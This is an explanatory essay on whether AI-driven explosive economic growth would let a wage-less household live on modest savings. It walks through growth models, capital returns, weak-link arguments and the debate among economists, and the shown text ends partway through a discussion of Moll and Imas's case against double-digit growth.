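# Explosive economic growth from AI, and whether a household can live through it on its capital

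## The question and the economics it needs

Explosive growth is conventionally defined as a rise in the output of a country, or of the whole world, of about 30 percent a year or more. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used this threshold for the world economy, which was then growing about a tenth as fast. Several economists think AI could cause such growth if AI and robots took over most of the work people now do for pay. A great many households would then lose their wages and have to live on public support, charity or what they own.

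Take a household that has only what it owns. It spends $12,000 a year, a very tight budget in a rich country, and it has savings of $120,000. (The sums scale: a household that spends five times as much needs five times the savings.) AI now does the work that its members used to do, nobody will hire them for anything else at a wage they could live on, and neither the state nor the AI companies send them money. If the savings earned nothing beyond inflation, they would last ten years. For the household to live on them indefinitely, five things have to hold:

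1. Economic growth speeds up a great deal.
2. It speeds up before the savings run out.
3. The particular assets that the household owns share in the growth.
4. Food, housing, energy and other necessities stay affordable.
5. The property still belongs to the household when it needs it.

A rich household could live on its investments without the acceleration, as some people do today, but this household cannot. It also needs all five conditions to hold at once. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The chances are surely not independent, though. For example, very fast growth would shorten the wait for high returns, but it might also favour new companies in which the household owns nothing.

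The conditions about prices and property are easy to overlook because most calculations of wealth take both for granted. A boom need not make everything cheaper. *The Economics of Transformative AI* raises the possibility that computers, robots and human labour become cheaper relative to other things, while energy, food and housing become more expensive. Owners can also lose their property to a state, other people or conceivably AI systems, through seizure, inflation or a confiscatory tax. Economists call this expropriation when the owner gets less than full payment. *Keeping capital is the challenge*, an essay on an online forum, imagines a less visible way to lose property, in which forgery becomes so cheap that ordinary investors can no longer prove what they own.

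### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For slow growth, dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut is inaccurate at high rates. At 100 percent a year, it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years instead of one year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | $100 after 10 years | $100 after 20 years |
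|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | $122 | $149 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | $163 | $265 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | $405 | $1,637 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $1,379 | about $19,000 |
| 100% | 1 year | $102,400 | about $105 million |

The top row is the historical rate for the United States, where output per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. The 15 percent row is the growth rate for 2030 in the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Even that scenario falls well short of explosive growth as defined here.

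Every row describes exponential growth, in which the rate stays the same and each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to output *Y*, so d*Y*/d*t* = *cY*² for some constant *c*. When output doubles, the growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half the time. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 10, 5 and 2.5. Output therefore rises sixteenfold in 37.5 years, while exponential growth with a doubling time of 20 years would take 80.

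Average growth over those four periods is about 3.5, 7, 15 and 32 percent a year. A hyperbolic path can therefore look unremarkable for decades. Here the average passes 30 percent only in the fourth doubling, which begins after 35 years. The remaining doublings (1.25 years, then seven and a half months, and so on) take only 2.5 more years in total, so the formula gives infinite output at year 40. No economy can produce that, so anyone who uses such a curve has to decide where it levels off.

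Whether the household can live on its capital depends heavily on when its wages stop. Suppose its savings earn the economy's average growth rate in each period. If its wages stop at the start of the 20-year doubling, the $120,000 runs out after about twelve and a half years, long before the boom. If they stop at the start of the 5-year doubling, the savings return nearly $18,000 in the first year, which is more than the household spends, and it grows richer from then on. The years between the loss of wages and the arrival of large returns are the household's waiting period.

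### Capital and what it earns

Capital is everything productive besides labour. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of a barber's chair and scissors. Land and other natural resources are often counted separately, because nobody can make more of them at will. In an economy run largely by AI, capital would include chips, data centres, robots and software. The word also covers financial claims on such things, like a share in a company that makes chips, and most savings are claims of this kind. A house is also capital, though all it produces is somewhere to live.

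The real return on an asset is what it earns in a year after inflation. A savings account that pays 5 percent while prices rise by 3 percent has a real return of about 2 percent. With physical capital, the owner must also subtract wear. Korinek and colleagues assume that without AI, capital in the United States earns 11.5 percent a year and loses 5 percent of its value to wear, which leaves a real return of 6.5 percent. At those rates, a $10,000 delivery van earns its owner $1,150 a year after fuel and the driver's pay, and $500 of that goes toward replacing the van, which leaves $650. These are averages for the whole capital stock, and a household that keeps its money in a bank may earn far less.

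The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. Korinek and colleagues put the US labour share at the conventional 60 percent, which leaves about 40 percent for capital. Trammell gives a historical range of 20 to 40 percent for the capital share in developed countries, and mentions a recent US figure as high as 44 percent for businesses outside farming. In a barber's shop with a 60/40 split, $60 of every $100 of income goes to the barbers and $40 to whoever owns the premises and equipment. If a machine cut the hair unaided, all $100 would go to the owner.

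Owners can gain only a limited amount from the replacement of workers alone. If the capital share rose from 40 to 100 percent and output stayed the same, the income of owners as a group would make a one-time rise to two and a half times its previous level. Any further gain would have to come from growth in output.

Full automation means that machines can do every task needed for production at no more than the cost of using a human. A robot that cooks as well as a chef but costs ten times as much does not meet the definition. People could still work under full automation. For example, some cafés might keep human baristas because customers like them. Trammell's definition requires only that capital be abundant and that each good or service have a machine-made version or close substitute. Under that definition, people might still work and even earn high wages.

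The remaining term, the elasticity of substitution, is the most technical, and much of the dispute about growth depends on it. It measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms raise the ratio in which they use it by about half a percent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people need one of each whatever the prices. Two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity.

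When machines become cheaper relative to wages, their share of firms' spending falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Suppose that firms spend $40 of every $100 on machines and $60 on people, and that the price of machine services then halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 1.4 times as many machine services per worker, which doesn't make up for the lower price, so spending on machines falls to about $32 of every $100. With an elasticity of 2, they use four times as many, and spending on machines rises to about $57. Economists call the two inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1, where the benefit of cheap machines goes more to the people who work with them, and substitutes when it is above 1, where it goes more to the machines' owners.

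Albrecht reports in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today are well below 1. Korinek and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks and set the elasticity between them at 0.5. A machine may replace a person completely in reviewing one particular contract, while contract review as a whole still needs the other tasks around it. A necessary task that machines cannot yet do, called a weak link, limits total output. For example, a restaurant with a hundred robot cooks and one human waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can manage.

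Later sums also need present value, which is the amount that someone must set aside now to have a given amount in the future. At a real return of 5 percent, $10,000 of spending ten years from now has a present value of

$10,000 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $6,140.

At 30 percent, the same spending costs only about $725 today. When the return changes from year to year, we divide by each year's growth factor in turn. A household's required capital is the smallest starting wealth that can pay for its spending indefinitely, and it equals the sum of the present values of all that spending. Returns in the early years strongly affect this sum because they are used to discount all later spending.

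### Enough to live on, or a share of the whole

A household might want to keep up its consumption, meaning the food, housing and other things it can buy, or it might want to keep its share of total wealth. Discussions of this subject often treat these two aims as one. Trammell separates them as one's "absolute future budget" and one's "place in the future distribution".

A household can grow much richer while its share of total wealth falls sharply. Suppose its wealth doubles every five years, after all its spending, while total wealth doubles every two and a half. After ten years the household owns four times as much as before, and total wealth is sixteen times as large. The household's share has fallen to a quarter of what it was, but it can buy far more than at the start if prices have not risen much. Its share can also fall when everyone earns the same return, if others spend less of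 theirs. With a return of 30 percent, our household would earn $36,000 on its $120,000 in the first year and spend $12,000 of that, so its wealth would grow by 20 percent, while the wealth of someone who spent nothing would grow by the full 30.

The opposite case is possible too. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, that if AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. The economy might then grow very fast while the ratio of rich people's wealth to poor people's stayed the same. This would be bleak for someone who hoped to rise in the world, though a family worried about paying for groceries might be content with it.

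The two aims also call for different behaviour. Trammell advises people who are not already among the richest, but want a real share of the future, to take unusually large risks, and warns that they will probably go bust. That is terrible advice for a household that lives on its savings. Such a household mainly needs to sustain its consumption, and its share matters mostly when it must bid against richer people for something in fixed supply. If its wealth grows fourfold while other buyers' wealth grows sixteenfold, it may no longer be able to afford a home on the same street.

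### Who holds which view

Writers on the subject disagree about growth and, separately, about ownership. A person can expect an enormous boom and still doubt that today's owners will keep the gains.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and push the labour share towards zero. Davidson calls explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

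*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) and *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) counter that weak links will slow any acceleration. Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's case gives a rough timescale in its title, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The economist Daniel Susskind adds that people may choose to keep humans in some jobs, such as teaching and medicine, whatever machines can do (reported by Dorrell in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*).

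The hopeful view of ownership is that modest savings would be enough, because returns in an explosive economy would soon exceed a household's spending. *Keeping capital is the challenge* partly agrees. It expects the value of capital to explode and sees investment as a way out for people without wages, but only while they can verify and defend what they own. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects human owners who invest well to become richer even as AI systems build up capital of their own and the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

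## The view that automation makes growth explode

The case for explosive growth begins with the reason that ordinary growth is slow, which is that machines need people to run them. Picture an economy with capital worth 300, output of 100 a year and a fixed number of workers. It reinvests 30 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear. In the first year it builds 30 of new capital, loses 15 and ends up with 315. That is 5 percent more machines, but the same workers have to run them, so output rises by less than 5 percent. How much less depends on α in the standard formula

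Y = AKᵅL¹⁻ᵅ

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. A 1 percent rise in capital alone raises output by α percent, and in a competitive economy α is also the capital share. With α at 0.4, the extra machines add about 2 percent to output in the first year. Wear meanwhile keeps taking 5 percent of a growing stock. Eventually it uses up everything the economy reinvests, and growth stops, with 3.2 times as much capital as at the start but only 59 percent more output.

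Rich economies have avoided this because technology has made each worker about 2 percent more productive each year. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question about AI is whether it will make machines such close substitutes for people that capital alone can drive growth.

### Production without workers

Suppose that machines can do all the work, including the work of building more machines. Labour drops out of the formula, α becomes 1, and output is simply proportional to capital:

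Y = AK

Economists call this the AK model. *A* is now output per unit of capital or, as Trammell and Korinek put it, "how many machines a machine can build per year". If *A* is one third, a robot that costs $30,000 turns out $10,000 worth of goods a year and pays for another robot after three years. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output, and a share *d* of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

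g = sA − d

With *d* at 5 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Output per unit of capital (*A*) | Share reinvested (*s*) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 30% | 5% | 14 years | 28% |
| 0.33 | 70% | 18% | 4.1 years | 28% |
| 0.67 | 70% | 42% | 2.0 years | 62% |

The top row has the same numbers as the first year of the economy with workers. Growth doesn't fade here as it did in that economy, because the thousandth robot is as useful as the first.

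An *A* of one third is close to today's ratio of output to capital. In Korinek and colleagues' figures for the United States, capital receives 40 percent of income and earns a return of 11.5 percent a year, so it is worth about three and a half years' output, which implies a ratio of about 0.29. Nobody knows what *A* would be after full automation, because it depends on the cost of robots that haven't been built yet.

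The return on capital is *A* − *d*, because the owner of a machine now receives everything it produces, less the wear. In the economy with workers, the owner received 40 percent of that output, and the return was about 8 percent. Reinvesting more does not change what a single machine earns, so the return is the same in the top two rows. At a return of 28 percent, the household with $120,000 would receive $34,000 in the first year if its savings earned the average return on all capital, which small savers may not get.

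Neither of the top two rows meets the 30 percent standard for explosive growth. With *A* at one third, even an economy that reinvested all its output would grow at only 28 percent. An economy that reinvested 70 percent would need an *A* of 0.5 to reach 30 percent growth, meaning that machines produce output worth their own cost in two years instead of three. Full automation is therefore not quite enough for explosive growth unless the machines are also cheap relative to what they make.

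People who live mainly on capital income currently save a larger share of it than people who live on wages save of theirs, so a shift of income towards owners could raise the share of output that is reinvested and make a figure of 70 percent more plausible. Trammell and Korinek also cite work that suggests the opposite, in which retired people hold most of the capital and are keen to spend.

With all three numbers fixed, growth is fast but exponential. For growth to accelerate, *A* has to rise. Suppose technology raises *A* by 2 percent a year and the economy reinvests 70 percent of its output. Output grows by about 20 percent a year at first, 30 percent after 17 years and 44 percent after 35. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. Inventors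 would have a strong reason to keep raising *A*, because once labour no longer limits output, improving machines is more profitable than improving workers.

Capital could boom even if machines did not take over all work. If machines could build one another without human help while haircuts and meals still needed people, capital might grow at 18 percent. Consumption would grow more slowly, at about 7 percent if α in those services were 0.4. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case and expect machines that capable to replace people more generally. They also argue that full automation could come without a breakthrough in robotics. If someone can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed cost, and wages keep rising, the machine will eventually cost less than the worker.

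### When machines also do the research

The most dramatic predictions come from a loop in which output pays for the research that raises *A*. In its simplest version, production uses a fixed number of workers and no capital, so output is proportional to technology. A constant share of output buys computers that do research, and each computer adds the same percentage to technology however advanced technology already is. When *A* doubles, output doubles, the economy can afford twice as many artificial researchers, and the growth rate of *A* doubles too. In symbols, the growth rate is *cA* for some constant *c*, so

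dA/dt = cA²

Dividing both sides by *A*² and integrating from a starting level *A*₀ gives

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − cA₀t)

The denominator reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*cA*₀), and at that date *A* is infinite. Since *cA*₀ is the growth rate at the start, an economy that starts at 2.5 percent a year gets there in 1/0.025 = 40 years. This is the hyperbolic path described earlier, with successive doublings taking 20, 10 and 5 years. Aghion and colleagues call it a Type II explosion, and mathematicians call the end point a finite-time singularity.

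Davidson argues that a similar loop explains why growth sped up over the past 10,000 years. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop stopped when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. AI would restart it, because an economy could again use its output to add workers, this time artificial ones.

The simple version overstates growth because it doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years. We can allow for this with a number *r*, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises permanently by 1 percent. They estimate that *r* is about a third for the economy as a whole.

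With capital back in production and machines doing all the research, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output, and some of that output becomes new capital, which raises output again. Output and capital each end up 1/(1 − α) percent higher. The extra output buys 1/(1 − α) percent more research, which improves technology by *r*/(1 − α) percent. If this last number, the loop gain, is above 1, each trip round the loop produces more than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. If it is below 1, the effects die away. With *r* at a third and α at today's 0.4, the gain is 0.56, so automating research alone does not make growth explode. But as machines take over production too, α approaches 1 and the gain rises without limit. If machines did all the production and all the research, growth would be hyperbolic however quickly ideas became harder to find.

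Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a proof that a loop gain of 1 is the dividing line. Aghion and colleagues had stated the result years earlier, but Philip Trammell found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the shorter proof that Jones published. It rescales capital and technology so that each one's growth depends only on the other (apart from wear), then combines the two equations into one of the type solved above. Wear doesn't change the dividing line because it removes a constant percentage of capital, while the percentage that the loop adds keeps rising.

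An economy just above the line could still take centuries to explode. If the growth rate rises in proportion to *A* raised to a power *p*, the singularity arrives after 1/(*p* × the initial growth rate) years. In the example above, *p* was 1. With *p* at 0.1, the same economy would take 400 years instead of 40.

*r* may be higher for AI research than for research in general. Trammell and Korinek point out that the efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it, which implies an *r* of about 5 if chip designers borrowed nothing from other fields. For AI software, they report a value above 1. Labs could also run many copies of their best artificial researcher, whereas expanding human research has meant recruiting less able people.

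Their review sorts the models by what machines take over. In simplified form:

| Machines take over | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology keeps improving | The rate keeps rising but stays finite |
| Production | A natural resource keeps a fixed share of income | Much faster than today, but steady |
| Research | Weak feedback | Somewhat faster, and still dependent on population growth |
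| Research | Strong feedback | Hyperbolic |
| Research | Experiments have to follow one another | Faster, up to a ceiling |
| Research | Inventions become obsolete before they pay | Uncertain |
| Both | Ideas do not get harder to find extremely fast | Hyperbolic |

The sixth row concerns incentives. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from the result for a while. If a better invention arrived every week, nobody would earn back the cost of the last one, and private research might stop even though the technology allowed more.

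Even weak feedback could bring a long burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if the software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, ten more doublings would take a little over eight years and multiply the number of artificial researchers by a thousand. With *r* at a third, a thousandfold rise in research effort eventually makes technology ten times as good, which would take more than a century at 2 percent growth a year.

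### How much automation the loop needs

This leaves open whether the loop could start while people still do most of the work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Better chips run more artificial researchers, who write better software, which makes each chip do more. Higher output also pays for more chips. The paper defines growth as explosive when its rate keeps rising, which is a different test from 30 percent a year. For this to happen, the technological and economic loops together must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, output reaches infinity within six years.

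*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by the same authors, says that if AI took over 13 percent of tasks in every sector, that would be enough to set off explosive growth. Taking over 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

A rough calculation shows how the threshold can be as low as 13 percent. AI labour equals spending on chips times chip efficiency times software efficiency. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks in every sector, 1 percent more AI labour means *f* percent more effort in each. With the values of *r* given above, chips then become about 5*f* percent more efficient and software about *f* percent. Output, and spending on chips with it, rises by about 1.5*f* percent, of which *f* comes from the AI labour itself and the rest from better technology in general. In total, 1 percent more AI labour leads to a further increase of 7.5*f*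 percent. The process sustains itself when 7.5*f* is greater than 1, so *f* must exceed about 13 percent.

Two thirds of that total comes from chips, and the chip estimate is the most doubtful. It credits chip researchers with all the improvement in chips, including what came from ideas in physics, chemistry and optics. If the true value were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 20 percent, which is still a modest share, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

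The result depends much more on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the calculation sets at 1. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out weak links. With weak links, abundant AI labour would soon run short of things to do, and the loop would fade. They reply that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. That is a much more demanding condition than automating 13 percent of tasks once.

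Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are about AI progress, and economic output might not accelerate with it. Potlogea and Ho (2025) model output in *AI and explosive growth redux* and report that surges in growth came more easily than expected.

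### Does the result balance on a knife edge?

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond objects that the AK model works only if α is exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth from accumulating capital eventually stops. If α is higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Hammond considers explosive growth a trivial consequence of the choice of α and thinks economists should treat the AK model as a toy.

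The mathematics is right, but "eventually" can be a very long time. With technology fixed and 70 percent of output reinvested, as in the second row of the first table, output stops rising at 2.8 times its starting level if α is 0.4, at 36 times if α is 0.7, and at about five trillion times if α is 0.95. In that last case growth starts at 17 percent a year and is still close to 13 percent when output has risen a hundredfold. A household making plans can therefore treat an α of 0.95 as if it were 1, but the difference between 0.4 and 0.95 matters a great deal.

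An α below 1 also limits growth less when technology improves. The economy then settles at a steady growth rate equal to the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year with an α of one third and by 20 percent with an α of 0.95.

Hammond reports a further reply from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Once research is part of the loop, growth can be hyperbolic with α as low as 0.68. They take *r* to be 0.32, so the loop gain, 0.32/(1 − α), is greater than 1 whenever α is above 0.68. Any loop gain above 1 makes growth explode, while steady exponential growth now requires a gain of exactly 1.

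Hammond answers that *r* will not stay at 0.32, and expects it to fall towards zero as researchers multiply and the easier discoveries run out, unless there is a major breakthrough. Aghion and colleagues raise a similar worry, that AI might be a better fisherman but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". If α were 0.95, the loop gain would stay above 1 until *r* fell to 0.05, less than a sixth of the current estimate. At an α of 0.7, a drop from 0.32 to 0.3 would be enough to bring the loop gain down to 1. Hammond's objection is therefore much stronger if machines do most things than if they do practically everything. Even Erdil and Besiroglu, who find explosive growth plausible, think that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

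Hammond also doubts that people could consume so much. A pizzeria might grow more efficient as it makes more pizza, but its customers will eventually want hamburgers, and what it has learned about pizza may not help. If owners reinvested everything instead of consuming, there would be no buyers for the final goods and profits would collapse. But growth at 18 percent doesn't require owners to reinvest everything. In that example people consume 30 percent of output, and their consumption grows as fast as everything else. The objection works only if people stop wanting more of anything that machines can make. Hammond expects an intelligence explosion and a large rise in growth, but finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 percent a year lasting long.

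### Physical limits

The people who use these models don't generally expect output to become infinite. They think the curve may describe the boom well for a time before something stops it. One limit is the time each improvement takes. Suppose a chip company's artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of chips. The faster chips let them do the next round in one year, then the next in six months, and after four years the formula gives infinite speed. But designing, building and testing each new generation of chips takes time. Toby Ord proves in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a loop made of separate steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps keep getting shorter, with no minimum length.

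Ord thinks it very unlikely that the steps could shrink that far. If they can't, growth would accelerate for a while, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Output would never become infinite, as it would in a singularity, but growth could still be explosive. If an economy's doubling time fell from 35 years to two and stayed there, output would grow by 41 percent a year.

A more familiar worry is that growth will run short of materials and energy. Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world does not have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Trammell and Korinek reply that less than 5 percent of world income goes to natural resources and that this share is not clearly rising, so scarcity does not seem to be holding growth back now. Rare-earth metals are spread thinly through much of the Earth's crust, and people can extract more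 of them with enough energy. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

A factor of five thousand is only about twelve doublings, though. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 18 percent a year would use up the margin in about 50 years, and growth of 42 percent in about 25. Better efficiency would lengthen these times, while the impossibility of covering the whole planet with solar panels would shorten them. Either way, the energy supply could support such growth for decades but not for centuries.

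The small share of income that resources receive today also doesn't rule out their limiting growth later. If machines became plentiful and energy did not, buyers would bid up the price of energy, and its share of income would rise. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. Trammell and Korinek accept that an irreplaceable resource would eventually stop growth, even with production and research fully automated. They expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because growth starts to slow only when the resource's share of income has risen enough to bring the loop gain below 1. With *r* at a third, that happens when the share reaches about a third, so the owners of machines would still receive most of the world's income then. If machines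 kept multiplying afterwards, nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of the scarce resource.

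## The view that unautomated work keeps growth moderate

Energy and materials may allow decades of fast growth, but weak links, the necessary tasks that machines cannot yet do, could limit output much sooner. Jones and Tonetti modeled this idea, fitted the model to American data since 1950 and used it to project AI's possible effects.

### Why unlimited software would add only 2 percent

In the model, production takes many tasks, all of them necessary. If the economy performs amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of each task, then in the simplest version total output is

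Y = (Y₁⁻ᵐ + Y₂⁻ᵐ + … + Yₙ⁻ᵐ)^(−1/m), where m = (1 − σ)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, *m* is positive, so an enormous Y₁ makes Y₁⁻ᵐ practically zero. That removes one term from the sum and leaves the others as they were. Output rises but stays finite. If every task except one became unlimited, output would equal the amount of that one task.

At an elasticity of 0.5, *m* is 1, and the formula works like a job done in stages. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, two of which go on software. If software became free and instant, the job would take 98 hours, and the same people would finish 100/98, or about 1.02, times as many jobs. In general, if a task accounts for a share *s* of output, making it unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent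 richer. For other elasticities, the multiple is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ):

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All mental work (a third of output) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but the last 5% of output | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At an elasticity of 1, every entry would be infinite. Davidson and colleagues' threshold of 13 percent assumes that value, which explains much of the disagreement between the two camps. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, from the lower end of published estimates. They also cite computers as evidence. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. One would expect this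 share to fall as computing gets cheaper if computing is a complement to everything else.

The table understates the gain because it holds the rest of the economy fixed, which leaves people idle once their work is automated. Suppose that capital, mental work and manual work each receive a third of income. If machines took over all the mental work, and everyone who used to do it moved to manual work and did it equally well, the supply of manual labour would double. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then double instead of rising by half. At 0.3, it would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. Many of these people would be less productive in manual work, so the real gain would probably fall between the two figures in each case. Either way, it is a one-time gain, and further growth depends on the tasks that are left.

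### What automation did in the past

In the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first, and the savings come later as the machine improves. Suppose a firm pays $100 for some typing, and a machine can now do it for $100 too. If the machine improves by 3.6 percent a year and the typist does not, the same typing costs $49 after 20 years.

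Jones and Tonetti use this logic to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from adding workers or machines. It equals the general rate of improvement, including that of people, plus the capital share times the extra speed at which machines improve. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

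so practically all the growth came from machines. This is less strange than it looks, because the data already take out the effect of more schooling. As Jones and Tonetti remark, a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than a graduate was in 1950.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms could use them only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become very cheap, and the capital share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent. With so little of the economy benefiting from better machines, 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. In this account, growth depends mainly on giving machines new tasks rather than improving them at old ones.

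To get this result, the authors had to estimate what share of tasks machines did in each decade. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and then to judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

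The 87 percent figure for lost growth is only as reliable as ChatGPT's judgement of what machines did in the 1950s, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If the true pace of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage over people would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the calculation would no longer show that automation mattered much. With ChatGPT's estimate but an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth would be 57 percent. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave that February, put automation's contribution at around half.

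### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, the model includes the same kind of research loop as the explosive models, and better machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, machines everywhere keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business as a whole. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

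If past patterns continue, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. If it rises steadily, people in 2075 will be about 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Jones gave slightly higher growth rates in slides from May 2026, but they are still moderate.

If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The May figures show faster growth, reaching 13 percent in 2040. Even so, explosive growth of 30 percent would be more than a decade away. The simulated economy also starts growing at more than 4 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

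Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, the economy turns into the AK model and growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, which is the paper's assumption for how fast people improve. The capital share then falls towards zero because machines are so plentiful that nobody pays much for them, which would be very bad for a household living on its capital. In the paper's baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the capital share stays near 37 percent.

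For that baseline, the authors calculate a number that plays the same role as the loop gain in the explosive models. It comes to 0.95 if past patterns continue and 2.06 if everything improves like computers. With a gain of 0.95 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, growth in income per person would eventually settle at

0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19%

a year. A gain of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and a gain slightly above 1 would give an explosion. So the weak-link model does not predict permanently moderate growth. It predicts a very long approach to whatever comes in the end. If past patterns continue, nobody could tell the three long-run cases apart from the growth figures for about 75 years, by which time most people now living on their savings will be dead.

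### What double-digit growth would require

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on one model. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, have bet money on a related claim, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, citing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. They also show that a textbook growth model can produce an economic explosion from numbers that look unremarkable.

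Even that would roughly double income in 15 years, and growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people a hundred times as rich in 30 years. Moll and Imas suspect that fewer people would predict double-digit growth if they first asked themselves how rich they expect to be. They argue that five assumptions would all have to hold for growth to be that fast.

Explosive growth would require automation to be fast and reach the whole economy. Moll and Imas expect long and variable lags between advances in AI capabilities and their effects on output. According to Jones's slides, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot race showed that they could work.

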